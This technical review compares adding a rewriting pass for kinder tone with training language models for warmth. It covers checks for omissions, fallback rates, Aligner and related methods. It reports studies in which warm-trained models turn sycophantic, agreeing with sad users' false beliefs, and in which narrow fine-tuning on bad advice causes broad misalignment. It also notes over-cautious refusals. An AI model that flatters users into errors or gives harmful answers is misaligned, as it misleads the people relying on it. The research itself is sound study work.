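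Even the better version missed nearly two thirds of the omissions. A rewriting pass should be easier to check, because a draft is usually shorter than a transcript and the rewrite has to keep all of the draft's claims. A team still needs to measure how often its reviewer misses omissions in its own answers, by deleting facts from good rewrites and counting how many deletions the reviewer finds. It should also count false alarms. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), the largest of three models restored 37.5% of the entries missing from answer lists, compared with 10 to 15% for the smaller two. But it also proposed more than five unsupported additions for each list that was already correct.

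#### Checking certainty separately

A reviewer that looks only for changed facts may accept a change in certainty. Under the guidelines that Wu and colleagues gave their human judges, "arguably outperforms" and "consistently outperforms" count as the same factual claim. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a more suitable check for rewritten mathematical papers. The system checks whether each part claims more or less than the original did and returns any unfaithful part to the rewriter.

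Some language models can reliably detect changes in certainty in single sentences. Belem and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 mini on sentences they had made more or less certain, usually by changing only a few words. It recognized 99 of 100 weakened claims and 91 of 100 strengthened ones when it reasoned before answering, compared with 88 and 80 when it didn't. The smaller GPT-5.4 nano, without reasoning first, recognized only 52 of the weakened claims and 69 of the strengthened ones.

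False alarms were a bigger problem. Among 100 pairs with little or no intended difference, GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning reported a change in 13 and gave inconsistent answers for another 25 when the texts were swapped. A service could treat inconsistent answers as "no change", as the researchers did in their main study, or send those cases to a person.

### Sending errors back for correction

A reviewer's findings can guide another attempt. FactCorrector, the evidence-based system from Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, uses them this way and keeps a new version only if evidence supports a larger share of its claims than before. The table shows the average share of supported claims in answers to questions from Reddit.

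| Model | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.62 | 0.84 |

These gains are large, but the same fact-checking method was used to guide the corrections and to score them. A human check of 30 answers was less favorable, finding that the system had fixed 67.4% of the wrong claims but fully preserved only 60.9% of the correct ones. The answers averaged 2.3 wrong claims and 4.4 correct ones, so a typical correction fixed about 1.6 errors and lost about 1.2 correct claims.

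The system also changed claims that needed no correction. In a deliberately difficult test, it received 100 true claims along with evidence for and against each. An AI judge found that the meaning was unchanged in 87 cases with Mixtral, 78 with Granite and 60 with Llama.

A tone rewriter could use the same loop with the draft as the only evidence. The reviewer would report that the seizure warning was missing, and the rewriter would restore it. *Automated Feedback Loops to Protect Text Simplification with Generative AI* (Nandiraju, Leroy and colleagues, 2025) tested something similar on 50 medical texts simplified by GPT-4. A program listed the medical terms missing from each simplified text, and GPT-4 worked them back in. Average similarity to the original rose to 0.916 when GPT-4 restored all the missing terms, compared with 0.876 for the three it considered most important and 0.863 for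 three chosen at random. Restoring more of the original terms naturally makes the texts more alike, but it could also bring back the jargon. The small gap between the other two scores suggests that GPT-4 was poor at judging which terms mattered.

A written guide may help newer models agree on how important a detail is. Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of medical details without a guide, and their agreement was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.18). Agreement was 0.66 with a guide, but with different models and a different set of details.

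The service needs to limit how many times it tries to repair a rewrite. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a summarization system that allows a fixed number of repairs and then drops any sentence that still fails. A summary can lose a sentence, but a rewrite would then leave out part of the original draft, so the service should show that draft instead.

### How often the service falls back to the draft

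In an invented example, a rewriter produces 1,000 rewrites, of which 20% are faulty. The check catches 80% of the faulty ones and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones.

| | Shown | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty rewrites | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Good rewrites | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Total | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

Users see the original draft instead of the rewrite for 24% of answers, which may also make the tone seem inconsistent to them. A third of the rejected rewrites were good, and 40 of the 760 rewrites shown (5.3%) were still faulty.

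The result depends heavily on the check. If all the faults were omissions and the check performed like Fox and colleagues' single-call version, the service would fall back to the draft only 12% of the time, but 14% of the rewrites shown would be faulty.

Retrying the rejected answers once would reduce fallbacks to the draft to 5.8% of all answers, because 182 of the 240 second attempts would pass at the rates in the table. The share of faulty rewrites among those shown would stay at 5.3%, but their number would rise from 40 to about 50 because users would see more rewrites. The real results could be worse, since a draft that caused one bad rewrite may well cause another.

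Falling back to the original draft can't fix an error in that draft. Checking also makes users wait longer, because the service can't safely show any of the rewrite until the check finishes.

### When not to rewrite

Jing and colleagues never rewrote answers that required a strict format, such as a single word, the letter of a multiple-choice option or a set of coordinates. A service can also skip code, quotations and text that the user asked for word for word. It should skip any draft that is already clear and kind.

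Rewriting very short drafts is also risky, because some models fill them out with invented details, as Luo and colleagues found with physicians' replies. In an emergency, the delay alone is a good reason to skip rewriting. Someone who asks what to do about an overdose needs instructions immediately, and a team can prepare and approve those in advance.

Rejection rates may reveal other types of answer to exclude from rewriting. If the check rejects most rewrites of answers about drug interactions, for example, the service is paying for rewrites that few users see, and the ones that pass may contain faults the check missed.

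### Sampling rewrites for expert review

Experts should regularly compare a random sample of the rewrites shown to users with the original drafts, because the check's own records don't include the faults it missed. Reviewing a separate sample of rejected rewrites shows how many good ones the check is blocking.

A small sample can miss rare faults. If experts find no faults in 300 randomly chosen rewrites, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). This assumes that the experts notice every fault, which is unlikely. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. If experts catch a third of the faults and find them in 2% of rewrites, the true rate is about 6%. A team can estimate how many faults its own experts miss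 by planting a few known errors in each sample.

Reviewing a larger share of the risky answers makes sense, but the overall estimate then has to be adjusted. Suppose 5% of rewrites contain a dose, and experts review 200 of these and 200 others. They find 12 faults in the first group (6%) and two in the second (1%). Combining the samples gives a rate of 3.5%, but the estimated rate for the whole service is 0.05 × 6% + 0.95 × 1%, or 1.25%. The faults in the first group are still more urgent, because they may include wrong doses.

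## Rewriting and training compared in experiments

The most direct comparison of rewriting with training favors rewriting, but it dates from 2024 and used a weak model. Later research found that a model's answers can become less accurate when developers train it to be warm, though researchers disagree about whether warmth is the cause. Developers can combine the two methods by using a rewriter's output as training data.

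### Aligner against three training methods

Ji and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot with no safety training. They left one copy unchanged and had Aligner, their trained rewriter, correct its answers. They changed the weights of other copies through supervised fine-tuning, RLHF or DPO, and compared the corrected answers with those from each trained model. The table shows Aligner's wins minus its losses, as a percentage of all comparisons, for four training datasets. The first dataset consists of the corrections by people and AI models that Ji and colleagues had gathered to train Aligner.

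| Training data | Aligner compared with | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and AI corrections | Fine-tuning | +23.1% | +0.4% |
| Human and AI corrections | RLHF | +24.4% | +21.9% |
| Human and AI corrections | DPO | +49.1% | +0.1% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RLHF | +8.7% | +8.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | DPO | +33.3% | +27.0% |
| HH-RLHF | RLHF | +9.6% | +3.4% |
| HH-RLHF | DPO | +5.6% | +30.9% |
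| UltraFeedback | RLHF | +25.5% | +13.1% |
| UltraFeedback | DPO | +27.2% | +6.1% |

Aligner did better on every score, though by very different margins. On harmlessness, fine-tuning and DPO matched Aligner when trained on the human and AI corrections. Ji and colleagues report that the models trained with RLHF or DPO tended either to answer too cautiously or to add helpful detail without recognizing a danger.

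In the paper's evaluations, GPT-4 gave a verdict with its reasons, and human annotators then checked it. Reading those reasons may have inclined the annotators to agree, so their check wasn't fully independent. GPT-4 was also instructed to avoid ties where it could, so even slight differences would count as wins or losses.

The rewriting system also had the advantage of a second model. Ji and colleagues built Aligner on Gemma and Llama 2, both newer than the model behind Alpaca-7B. Aligner received both the question and the draft, so it could use its own knowledge to improve the answer. A fairer test would include Aligner's base model, fine-tuned to answer the same questions directly. In the earlier work by Vernikos and colleagues, a small model did slightly better at summarization without drafts than with them.

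Ji and colleagues also argue that Aligner takes fewer resources to train. They estimate that training a 70-billion-weight model with DPO takes 11.25 times the resources of training a 7-billion-weight Aligner, and that RLHF takes 22.5 times. They appear to assume that developers adjust all of the large model's weights. Many developers now use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. One research team discussed below used LoRA to fine-tune a 70-billion-weight model on three graphics processors. Training is also done only once, while a rewriter adds computation to every answer.

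#### Stronger upstream models

How much a rewriter helps depends heavily on how well developers have already trained the upstream model. Ji and colleagues tested their 7-billion-weight Aligner on two collections of questions about harmful topics. It raised Alpaca-7B's harmlessness by 47.0% on one and 70.7% on the other. For Llama 2 70B Chat, which Meta had already trained with RLHF, the gains were 2.4% and 4.1%. That model's helpfulness rose by 5.2% on one collection and fell by 6.6% on the other.

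GPT-4 had also been trained extensively, yet Aligner raised its harmlessness by 25.8 and 28.0%. The researchers attributed much of this gain to GPT-4's tendency to refuse to answer, since Aligner could add an explanation to a bare refusal. A rewriter can therefore still help a well-trained model, but mainly when the model has a specific fault that the rewriter can fix.

Most teams today would be adding a rewriter to a model that has already had extensive preference training, and their alternative would be to train that model further. An experiment on Alpaca-7B can't show which would work better. Lou and colleagues' tests of the newer sentence-by-sentence system don't settle this either, because they compared it with the unmodified upstream model and with Aligner, but not with a trained version of the upstream model. They also note that on tasks that need ability as well as good behavior,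 the results of correctors like Aligner depend heavily on how capable the corrector is. This weakness could matter more with strong upstream models.

### What training for warmth does to accuracy

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) created their training data by rewriting ChatGPT's answers. They took 3,667 answers from 1,617 conversations that users had shared publicly, and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each answer to be warmer while preserving its exact meaning and factual accuracy. The researchers checked 50 of the rewrites against the originals.

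They then fine-tuned five models on the warm answers: Llama 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o. Warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested the versions from that point. The test had 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA and MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded as questions about a relative or partner), plus 125 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers.

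The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets. Average error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages.)

The researchers also added a sentence to each question in which the user expressed a feeling, described their relationship with the model, or mentioned how much was at stake. In some versions, the user also suggested a wrong answer. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals. The estimates come from several statistical models, so small differences between rows mean little.

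| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 |
| A wrong answer | 11.0 |
| A wrong answer and an emotion | 12.1 |

In the paper's main example, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, while the warm model sympathizes and agrees. This pattern is especially bad for a service meant to be kind, because its answers are least accurate for the users who most need kindness.

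#### Checking that warmth was the cause

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the training examples contain, so Ibrahim and colleagues tried to rule out explanations other than warmth for the increase in errors. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on school-level maths problems and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models' answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

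The most important control was "cold" training. GPT-4o rewrote the same answers to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral, and the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the rewritten answers. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. The published version is stronger on this point than an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), which had cold controls for only two models.

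The control for the third model, GPT-4o, is less well matched than the other two. Cold training was unstable at first, so the researchers used a learning rate multiplier of 0.1, compared with 0.25 for warm training. The learning rate determines how much each example changes the model's weights, so training at a lower rate might have done less damage regardless of tone.

The researchers also gave three of the original models the same warmth instructions in a system prompt, with no training. This sometimes made answers less accurate too, although the drops were smaller and less consistent than after training. They reached 14 points for Qwen 32B and 12 for Llama 70B when the user suggested a wrong answer.

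### The argument that warmth isn't to blame

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) argues that these experiments lacked a necessary control, a model fine-tuned on the same conversations with no change of tone. Without that control, the experiments can't rule out that the damage came from training on conversations very different from the test questions.

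They built a larger training set with 15,870 conversations from the same source. One version kept the original answers and another had warm rewrites. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model of similar size on each version. The table shows how much each model's score changed after fine-tuning, in percentage points. MASK tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure.

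| Test | Llama, no change of tone | Llama, warm | Qwen, no change of tone | Qwen, warm | DeepSeek, no change of tone | DeepSeek, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | −14 | +2 | +1 | −3 | −27 | −23 |
| TruthfulQA | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| TriviaQA | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| MedQA | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |
| MASK (honesty) | −16 | −8 | +32 | +34 | −26 | −11 |

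Training with no change of tone often lowered scores as much as warm training did, or more. On the three tests of factual knowledge (TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA), the warm models scored higher on average, by less than half a point. This is good evidence that fine-tuning a small model on a large set of old chat logs can lower its scores, whatever the tone.

Shi and colleagues' result doesn't fully answer Ibrahim and colleagues, partly because the tests differ. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, while the earlier study found that scores fell on open-ended questions but hardly at all on a multiple-choice test. Both studies used open-ended questions from TriviaQA. On those, warm training lowered Llama's and Qwen's scores by four points more than training with no change of tone. That is close to the earlier study's average loss of 4.9 points, although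 the DeepSeek result goes in the opposite direction.

The new experiment also had little chance of detecting whether warmth increases sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. All three untrained models already gave the sycophantic answer more than 90% of the time.

Some of the maths results also look fragile. Llama's GSM8K score fell from 0.39 to 0.25 after training with no change of tone. Giving the untrained model a warm system prompt raised its score to 0.65, which the researchers attribute to the structure of a detailed prompt. Since a prompt about tone can change the score this much, the 14-point fall after training may have little to do with lost knowledge.

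The cold models' results are the hardest to reconcile with the new argument. These models trained on the same conversations as the warm ones but lost little or no accuracy. This may be because GPT-4o had rewritten every answer in the cold training set, whereas the models trained with no change of tone learned from ChatGPT's original answers, which may have been worse. Another possible explanation is that the new training set was almost ten times larger. Neither research team tested these explanations.

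#### Matching the training data to the task

Shi and colleagues next built a smaller set of 4,803 examples from the training portions of 10 datasets, chosen to match the abilities they were testing. GPT-4o wrote one set of answers in a warm tone throughout and another in a tone suited to the subject: direct for maths, logic and law, firm for questions that invite sycophancy, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support.

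Training on this data did much less damage. With warm answers, GSM8K scores fell by one point for Llama and four for Qwen and didn't change for DeepSeek. TruthfulQA scores fell by at most two points. Practice on material so close to the tests probably protected the scores, so the result may not carry over to a service whose users ask about any topic.

Warm training on the matched data still lowered honesty scores on MASK for all three models, by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen and 13 for DeepSeek. Training with a tone suited to the subject changed the scores by −8, +20 and −6 points, respectively. Shi and colleagues didn't also train the models on this data without changing its tone, so it isn't certain that warmth caused the losses, but they fit the earlier finding better than the paper's title suggests.

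Varying the tone by subject also helped when the researchers used only a system prompt. Telling GPT-4o mini to be warm in every answer lowered its TriviaQA score from 0.73 to 0.62. Telling it to be warm on emotional subjects and direct on factual ones gave the best TriviaQA score of the eight prompts they tried.

Both causes are probably real. Fine-tuning on poorly matched conversations can by itself damage a model, and training for warmth can add errors, especially when the user is upset or mistaken. The new experiments used models with about 8 billion weights, so they are weak evidence about larger models.

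### What this means for a rewriting pass

A rewriting pass might avoid some of these errors. The upstream model isn't trained or instructed to be warm, so the request for warmth can't influence whether its draft corrects the user's mistake. But the rewriter is instructed to be supportive, and it usually reads the question too, including the user's sadness and wrong belief, so it could soften or remove the correction.

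As far as their papers show, neither Ibrahim and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues tested a separate rewriting pass, so neither study proves that rewriting is safer than training. Researchers could easily test this by having a warm rewriter rephrase the original models' answers to the same test questions, then marking the rewrites in the same way as the other answers.

Ibrahim and colleagues had 3,667 warm rewrites but describe checking only 50. Even if all 50 were accurate, up to about 6% of the full set could have been faulty (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). It is therefore unclear whether the warm models learned to be less accurate from the warm tone alone or partly from errors in the rewrites.

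### Does training add anything new?

The choice between rewriting and training also depends on what training can add to a model. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) argue that alignment training, which turns a base model into a helpful assistant, mostly selects and combines answers the base model could already give.

Researchers sampled five answers per question from the base version of Llama 2 7B and compared them with one answer from the chat version. The questions were open-ended or controversial, so they had many possible good answers. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base answer was and how much of its information also appeared in the chat answer. Information missing from the chat answer usually came from an unhelpful base answer. The chat answers were longer and often covered points that the base model had spread over several answers. On controversial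 yes-or-no questions, the base model mostly took one side, while the chat model more often presented both.

They then tried to get the base model to imitate the chat model through prompting alone. The most successful prompt included three example answers and a summary of the chat model's answer to the same question. They measured similarity from the words in each answer, after reducing them to their stems:

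similarity = number of distinct words in both answers / number of distinct words in either answer

On the open-ended questions, the closest of the base model's five attempts had an average similarity of 0.33 to the chat answer, compared with 0.34 between two chat answers to the same question. On the controversial questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36. The comparison favors the base model because it sets the best of five attempts against an average, and because the summary had already supplied the content. The results show that the base model can write such an answer, but they don't show that it would include the same points without the summary.

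A simpler prompt, with three fixed examples and no summary, better indicates what a team could achieve without training. It raised the base model's helpfulness on controversial questions from 2.21 to 4.00 out of 5. The chat model scored 4.78, so prompting achieved about 70% of the improvement that training did. Lake and colleagues tested models of up to 7 billion weights on two sets of questions in English, so larger models and newer training methods may behave differently.

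If their argument is right, a good prompt may be enough to get a kind tone from a rewriter, because a capable model can probably already produce one. But training can also change which content the upstream model tends to choose, while a rewriter has to work with the draft it receives. Suppose a model mentions the risk of stomach ulcers in three out of ten answers about ibuprofen. Training on complete answers might raise that to nine out of ten. A faithful rewriter would make all ten answers kinder, but seven of them would still lack the warning.

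Selection can also reduce accuracy. A model might correct a sad user's mistake in some of its answers and go along with it in others. Training that favors warm answers could make the model go along with such mistakes more often, even if no training example contains a false statement. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly suggest that the human conversations a model learns from often involve conflicts between warmth and honesty.

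### Using rewrites as training data

A team can also train the upstream model on rewrites of its own answers, so that it gives the better version without a rewriter. Ji and colleagues tried this with Alpaca-7B. For fine-tuning, they used Aligner's corrections as the answers to imitate. For RLHF and DPO, they treated each correction as preferable to the original answer.

The table shows the newly trained models' results alongside those from using Aligner live. Each score is wins minus losses against the original Alpaca-7B, averaged over the two sets of questions about harmful topics. The researchers didn't directly compare the two approaches.

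| Use of Aligner's corrections | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Live rewriting | +36.6% | +58.9% |
| Fine-tuning | +14.0% | +63.7% |
| RLHF | −38.9% | +62.6% |
| DPO | −51.3% | +57.1% |

Fine-tuning kept the gain in harmlessness but less than half of the gain in helpfulness. RLHF and DPO made the model much less helpful than before training, because its answers became cautious and contained less information. With a newer 13-billion-parameter model, RLHF raised helpfulness by 21.6% and DPO lowered it by 9.6%, so the problem was smaller but remained. A team that plans to replace its rewriter with a trained model should therefore expect to lose some of the benefit and measure how much.

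Ji and colleagues ran three rounds in which they trained a new Aligner, had it correct the upstream model's answers, and trained the upstream model on the resulting pairs. Helpfulness rose in every round, and the answers also became safer. Three rounds of ordinary RLHF or DPO improved helpfulness but left the answers unsafe. According to the researchers, this is because ordinary preference data contains answers unlike those the model being trained would write, and the mismatch grows each round. Corrections of the model's own answers stay closer to its usual output.

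*InCo-DPO* (2025) supports only part of this explanation. The researchers trained a Gemma 2 model with help from Qwen2.5 and measured how typical each kind of training answer was of that model. Rewrites scored 0.68, above answers written entirely by another model (0.54) but well below the model's own answers (0.91). An alternative method, having one model continue an answer that another had started, scored 0.90.

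With ordinary DPO, training on rewrites scored 68.4% on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, compared with 71.9% for continuations. When the researchers gave more weight to answers that the model was likely to write itself, rewrites scored higher, at 75.7% against 73.1%. On a second, harder test, continuations scored higher with both methods. Rewrites can be good training data, but they may need a training method that accounts for how their style differs from the model's own.

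#### Correcting harmful examples

Rewriting can also repair a training set that contains harmful answers. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Correct, Don't Delete* compares the usual remedy, deleting the harmful examples, with having a rewriter correct them.

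The experiment used Qwen2.5 14B and a training set with 6,849 examples of bad medical advice and an equal number of ordinary conversations. The table shows how often the trained model gave misaligned answers to 56 questions on other subjects, averaged over three training runs.

| Change to the bad medical examples | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5% |
| A quarter deleted | 26.8% |
| A quarter corrected | 19.5% |
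| Half deleted | 26.3% |
| Half corrected | 14.1% |
| A tenth reworded, with the bad advice kept | 29.6% |

Correcting the examples worked much better than deleting them. It also improved the model's medical answers. When a quarter of the examples were changed, those answers scored 12.9 points higher out of 100 after correction than after deletion. Correction also worked better than deletion for a Gemma model and for bad financial advice.

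Rewording a tenth of the bad examples without changing their advice had no clear benefit. Even correcting a tenth of them lowered the rate only to 24.8%, so the comparison isn't conclusive. But it suggests that the improvement came from better content, which a tone rewriter isn't supposed to provide.

Corrected answers also helped after the model had become misaligned. A short round of further training on them reduced the share of misaligned answers from 28.5% to 2.4%, while the same amount of training on ordinary conversations reduced it to 14.9%. Training on correct answers to different medical questions reduced it to 2.5%. A team repairing a model may therefore not need to find and correct the original bad examples, although the experiment didn't test whether the repair would last through later training.

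#### When the rewriter makes mistakes

Training on rewrites can pass the rewriter's errors on to the upstream model. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, a few of the corrected answers still contained bad advice, and the reworded examples had subtler faults, such as "often considered harmless" becoming "completely safe". When a live rewriter makes that change, it affects one answer, and a reviewer can still find the fault by comparing the answer with the draft. A model trained on many such rewrites could learn to overstate safety in general, and reviewers would have no draft to check its answers against.

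Training gives a team more time to check rewrites because no user is waiting for the answer. The team can run slower checks and discard any doubtful pair. It also has to test the trained model, and multiple-choice tests can miss large differences in written answers. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, the models' scores on multiple-choice medical tests stayed within a point of the original model's, while the quality of their written medical advice varied by more than 50 points out of 100. Tests of a model trained on warm rewrites should therefore use open-ended questions, including some from users who are upset and wrong about the facts.

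## What a rewriter cannot change

A rewriting pass changes only the text it receives, so it can't supply what the upstream model left out or undo actions the model has taken. It also adds cost and delay, and it can make a wrong answer more convincing. Researchers have measured the delay, the damage a weak rewriter can do, and how warm wording affects people who read wrong answers. The effects of rewriting on later turns of a conversation are still a matter of argument.

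### Missing and evasive answers

Barone and colleagues publish five models' direct answers to a question about the side effects of ibuprofen. The researchers didn't run a rewriter on these answers, but they are good examples of the drafts one might receive.

| Model | Side effects in its answer |
|---|---|
| Mixtral | Nausea, headache, dizziness, stomach pain; a higher risk of ulcers with long use |
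| Med-PaLM 2 | Stomach discomfort, nausea, headache, dizziness; rarely ulcers or kidney problems |
| GPT-5 | Mild stomach discomfort, nausea or dizziness, "usually temporary" |
| Claude | "Discomfort or sensitivity" in some people |
| Gemini | None; it refuses and refers the user to a professional |

A rewriter given Gemini's refusal and the study's rewriting prompt, which forbids new information, might write, "I'm sorry, I can't tell you about the side effects of particular medicines. A healthcare professional can help you with this." This version is kind and completely faithful to the original, but it still doesn't tell the user that ibuprofen can cause ulcers.

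GPT-5's answer is a harder case because it looks complete. It omits ulcers and describes the effects it lists as mild and usually temporary. A more reassuring rewrite could further suggest that the drug is harmless. A reviewer who compared the rewrite only with the draft might find nothing wrong.

If the instruction allows additions, the rewriter can supply the ulcer warning from its own knowledge. It then also has to decide what else the answer should include, such as kidney problems, which Med-PaLM 2 mentioned and the physician's answer didn't. It can make mistakes in what it adds, and comparing the rewrite with the draft won't catch them because the draft doesn't cover the new material. The service would have to check every addition against an outside source.

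Before rewriting, software could check for refusals and vague answers and send those questions back to the upstream model with a request for specifics. That would help with drafts like Gemini's and Claude's, but probably not with GPT-5's, which gives no sign that anything is missing.

### Can a small rewriter improve a large model's answers?

*PURE* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that a small rewriter limits how helpful the final answer can be. The large upstream model knows more, but it has already written its answer when the rewriter starts, so any improvement has to come from the smaller model's knowledge.

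One alternative is to rewrite the question instead of the answer. A model with 7 billion parameters labels each question as risky or safe. It passes safe questions on unchanged and turns risky ones into harmless questions on the same topic. The large model then writes the whole answer, drawing on all its training.

Yao and colleagues compared PURE with Aligner, the trained rewriter from Ji and colleagues, using Vicuna-33B as the upstream model. GPT-4 judged the answers to three sets of harmful questions. On average, PURE led by 13.3% for helpfulness and 7.8% for harmlessness, but its helpfulness results ranged from a lead of 41.0% on one set to a deficit of 13.7% on another.

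These results don't show that the rewriter's limited knowledge caused the difference, because the two systems also answered different questions. PURE can't replace a tone rewriter because it leaves safe questions alone, so a harsh answer to a safe question would stay harsh.

The results from Ji and colleagues are partly evidence against the argument. Their rewriter improved over-cautious answers by adding information. With the 7-billion-weight version, helpfulness rose most for Claude 2's answers (by 58.4% and 69.4% on two sets of questions). A larger rewriter didn't always do better. On Llama 2 70B Chat's answers, the 2-billion-weight version raised helpfulness by 17.8% and 21.3%, more than either larger version.

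The rewriter's size mattered more on a test of reasoning about dialogues. With GPT-4 as the upstream model, the gain was 2.3% for the smallest rewriter, 6.2% for the middle one and 9.7% for the largest. The gains were mostly far higher for weaker upstream models, as we would expect from Yao and colleagues' argument.

The strongest evidence for a bottleneck comes from *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025). The researchers trained their own small versions of Aligner and tested them on general questions using AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answer to GPT-4's. A fine-tuned 8-billion-weight Llama model won 8.6% of comparisons by itself and 2.8% after a 1-billion-weight rewriter rewrote its answers. A 3-billion-weight rewriter reduced the win rate of a fine-tuned 14-billion-weight Qwen model from 17.5% to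 9.3%. The rate hardly changed for a less thoroughly fine-tuned version of the same Qwen model.

The researchers were promoting a rival method, so they had less reason to get the best results from Aligner. The different tests may also explain much of the disagreement. Ji and colleagues measured helpfulness on questions about harmful topics, where a small model can improve a refusal by adding a sensible explanation. Answers to general questions depend more on knowledge and skill, and a small model can easily make a good answer worse by rewriting it.

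This weakness should matter less for a tone rewriter, which isn't supposed to add knowledge. If a small rewriter still damages good drafts, a team can use a larger one or the upstream model, at a higher cost per answer.

### Cost and waiting time

A rewriter can't start until the draft is complete. If a model writes 80 tokens a second, a 400-token draft takes five seconds, so the user waits at least that long for the first word, which could otherwise appear almost immediately. A rewrite of the same length, written at the same speed, takes another five seconds, so a service that checks the whole rewrite before showing it displays nothing for at least ten.

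The system also writes 800 tokens instead of 400, and the rewriter has to read the question, the instruction and the draft. Using a smaller model as the rewriter can keep the total computation from doubling, because smaller models need less computation per token. *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* counts one pass through a 1-billion-weight model as an eighth of a pass through an 8-billion-weight one. By that estimate, a 1-billion-weight rewriter would add only about an eighth to the computation the larger model needs to write the answer, but a rewriter of that size did very badly in the paper's tests.

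#### Correcting one sentence at a time

Stream Aligner shortens the wait by correcting each sentence before the upstream model writes the next. If the first sentence in the invented example has 24 tokens, the corrector can start after 0.3 seconds instead of five. Lou and colleagues found that the delay before the first token was ten times as long with Aligner as with Stream Aligner. Stream Aligner also took 20% less time per token.

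Correcting sentence by sentence also makes better use of the upstream model's knowledge. On maths problems, Stream Aligner with a 2-billion-parameter corrector performed about as well as Aligner with a 70-billion-parameter one. Stream Aligner still takes more computation than the upstream model alone.

#### The Residual Alignment Model

The Residual Alignment Model, the method proposed in the importance-sampling paper, goes further and combines two models at every token. The large model stays fixed during this training, while developers train a small one to favor the kind of answer they want. The combined probability of an answer is proportional to the product of the two models' probabilities:

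P(answer | question) ∝ P_large(answer | question) × P_small(answer | question)

Calculating this for every possible answer would be impractical, so the system works one token at a time. The large model draws several candidates for the next token. The small model gives each candidate a weight, and the system picks one at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If the candidates are "No", "Sadly" and "Unfortunately", with weights 0.02, 0.06 and 0.02, the system picks "Sadly" 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. It shows the chosen token to the user immediately, and both models continue from there.

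On AlpacaEval 2, adding a 1-billion-parameter model in this way raised the win rate of the fine-tuned Llama model from 8.6% to 10.6% and that of the fine-tuned Qwen model from 17.5% to 17.9%. The researchers report no waiting times, so the claim that the delay is minimal is based on the method's design.

This faster method requires both models to use the same vocabulary of tokens, which rules out many pairs of open models and makes the method hard to use with closed ones. It also produces no draft, so the service can't compare two versions or fall back to the original. For a short answer, keeping those options may be worth a few seconds of waiting.

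### Actions and other uses of the model

A rewriter cannot change the original model's reasoning, its choice of what to say, or its use of tools. Suppose an assistant cancels the wrong medical appointment and then writes, "Appointment cancelled." The rewriter can make this message friendlier, but the patient has still lost the appointment. If the assistant also emails the clinic, the email keeps its original wording unless the service sends it through the rewriter too.

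A rewriter cannot change what a model has already done, because it sees the text only after the model has acted. Controls on actions have to come earlier, for example by asking the user to confirm a cancellation. The rewriter should also leave alone the commands that a model sends to other software, since a reworded command may not run.

Anyone who uses the upstream model without the rewriter gets its original behaviour. A company might add the rewriter to its public chatbot and forget that its staff use the same model through another program. Training the upstream model would change its behaviour in both programs.

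Leaving the upstream model unchanged also has advantages. Its drafts avoid the increase in sycophancy that Ibrahim and colleagues found after training models for warmth, and a team can remove the rewriter without retraining anything.

### Later turns in a conversation

A chatbot usually receives the earlier messages along with each new question. If a service rewrites its answers, its developers have to decide whether that history contains the original drafts or the rewrites the user saw.

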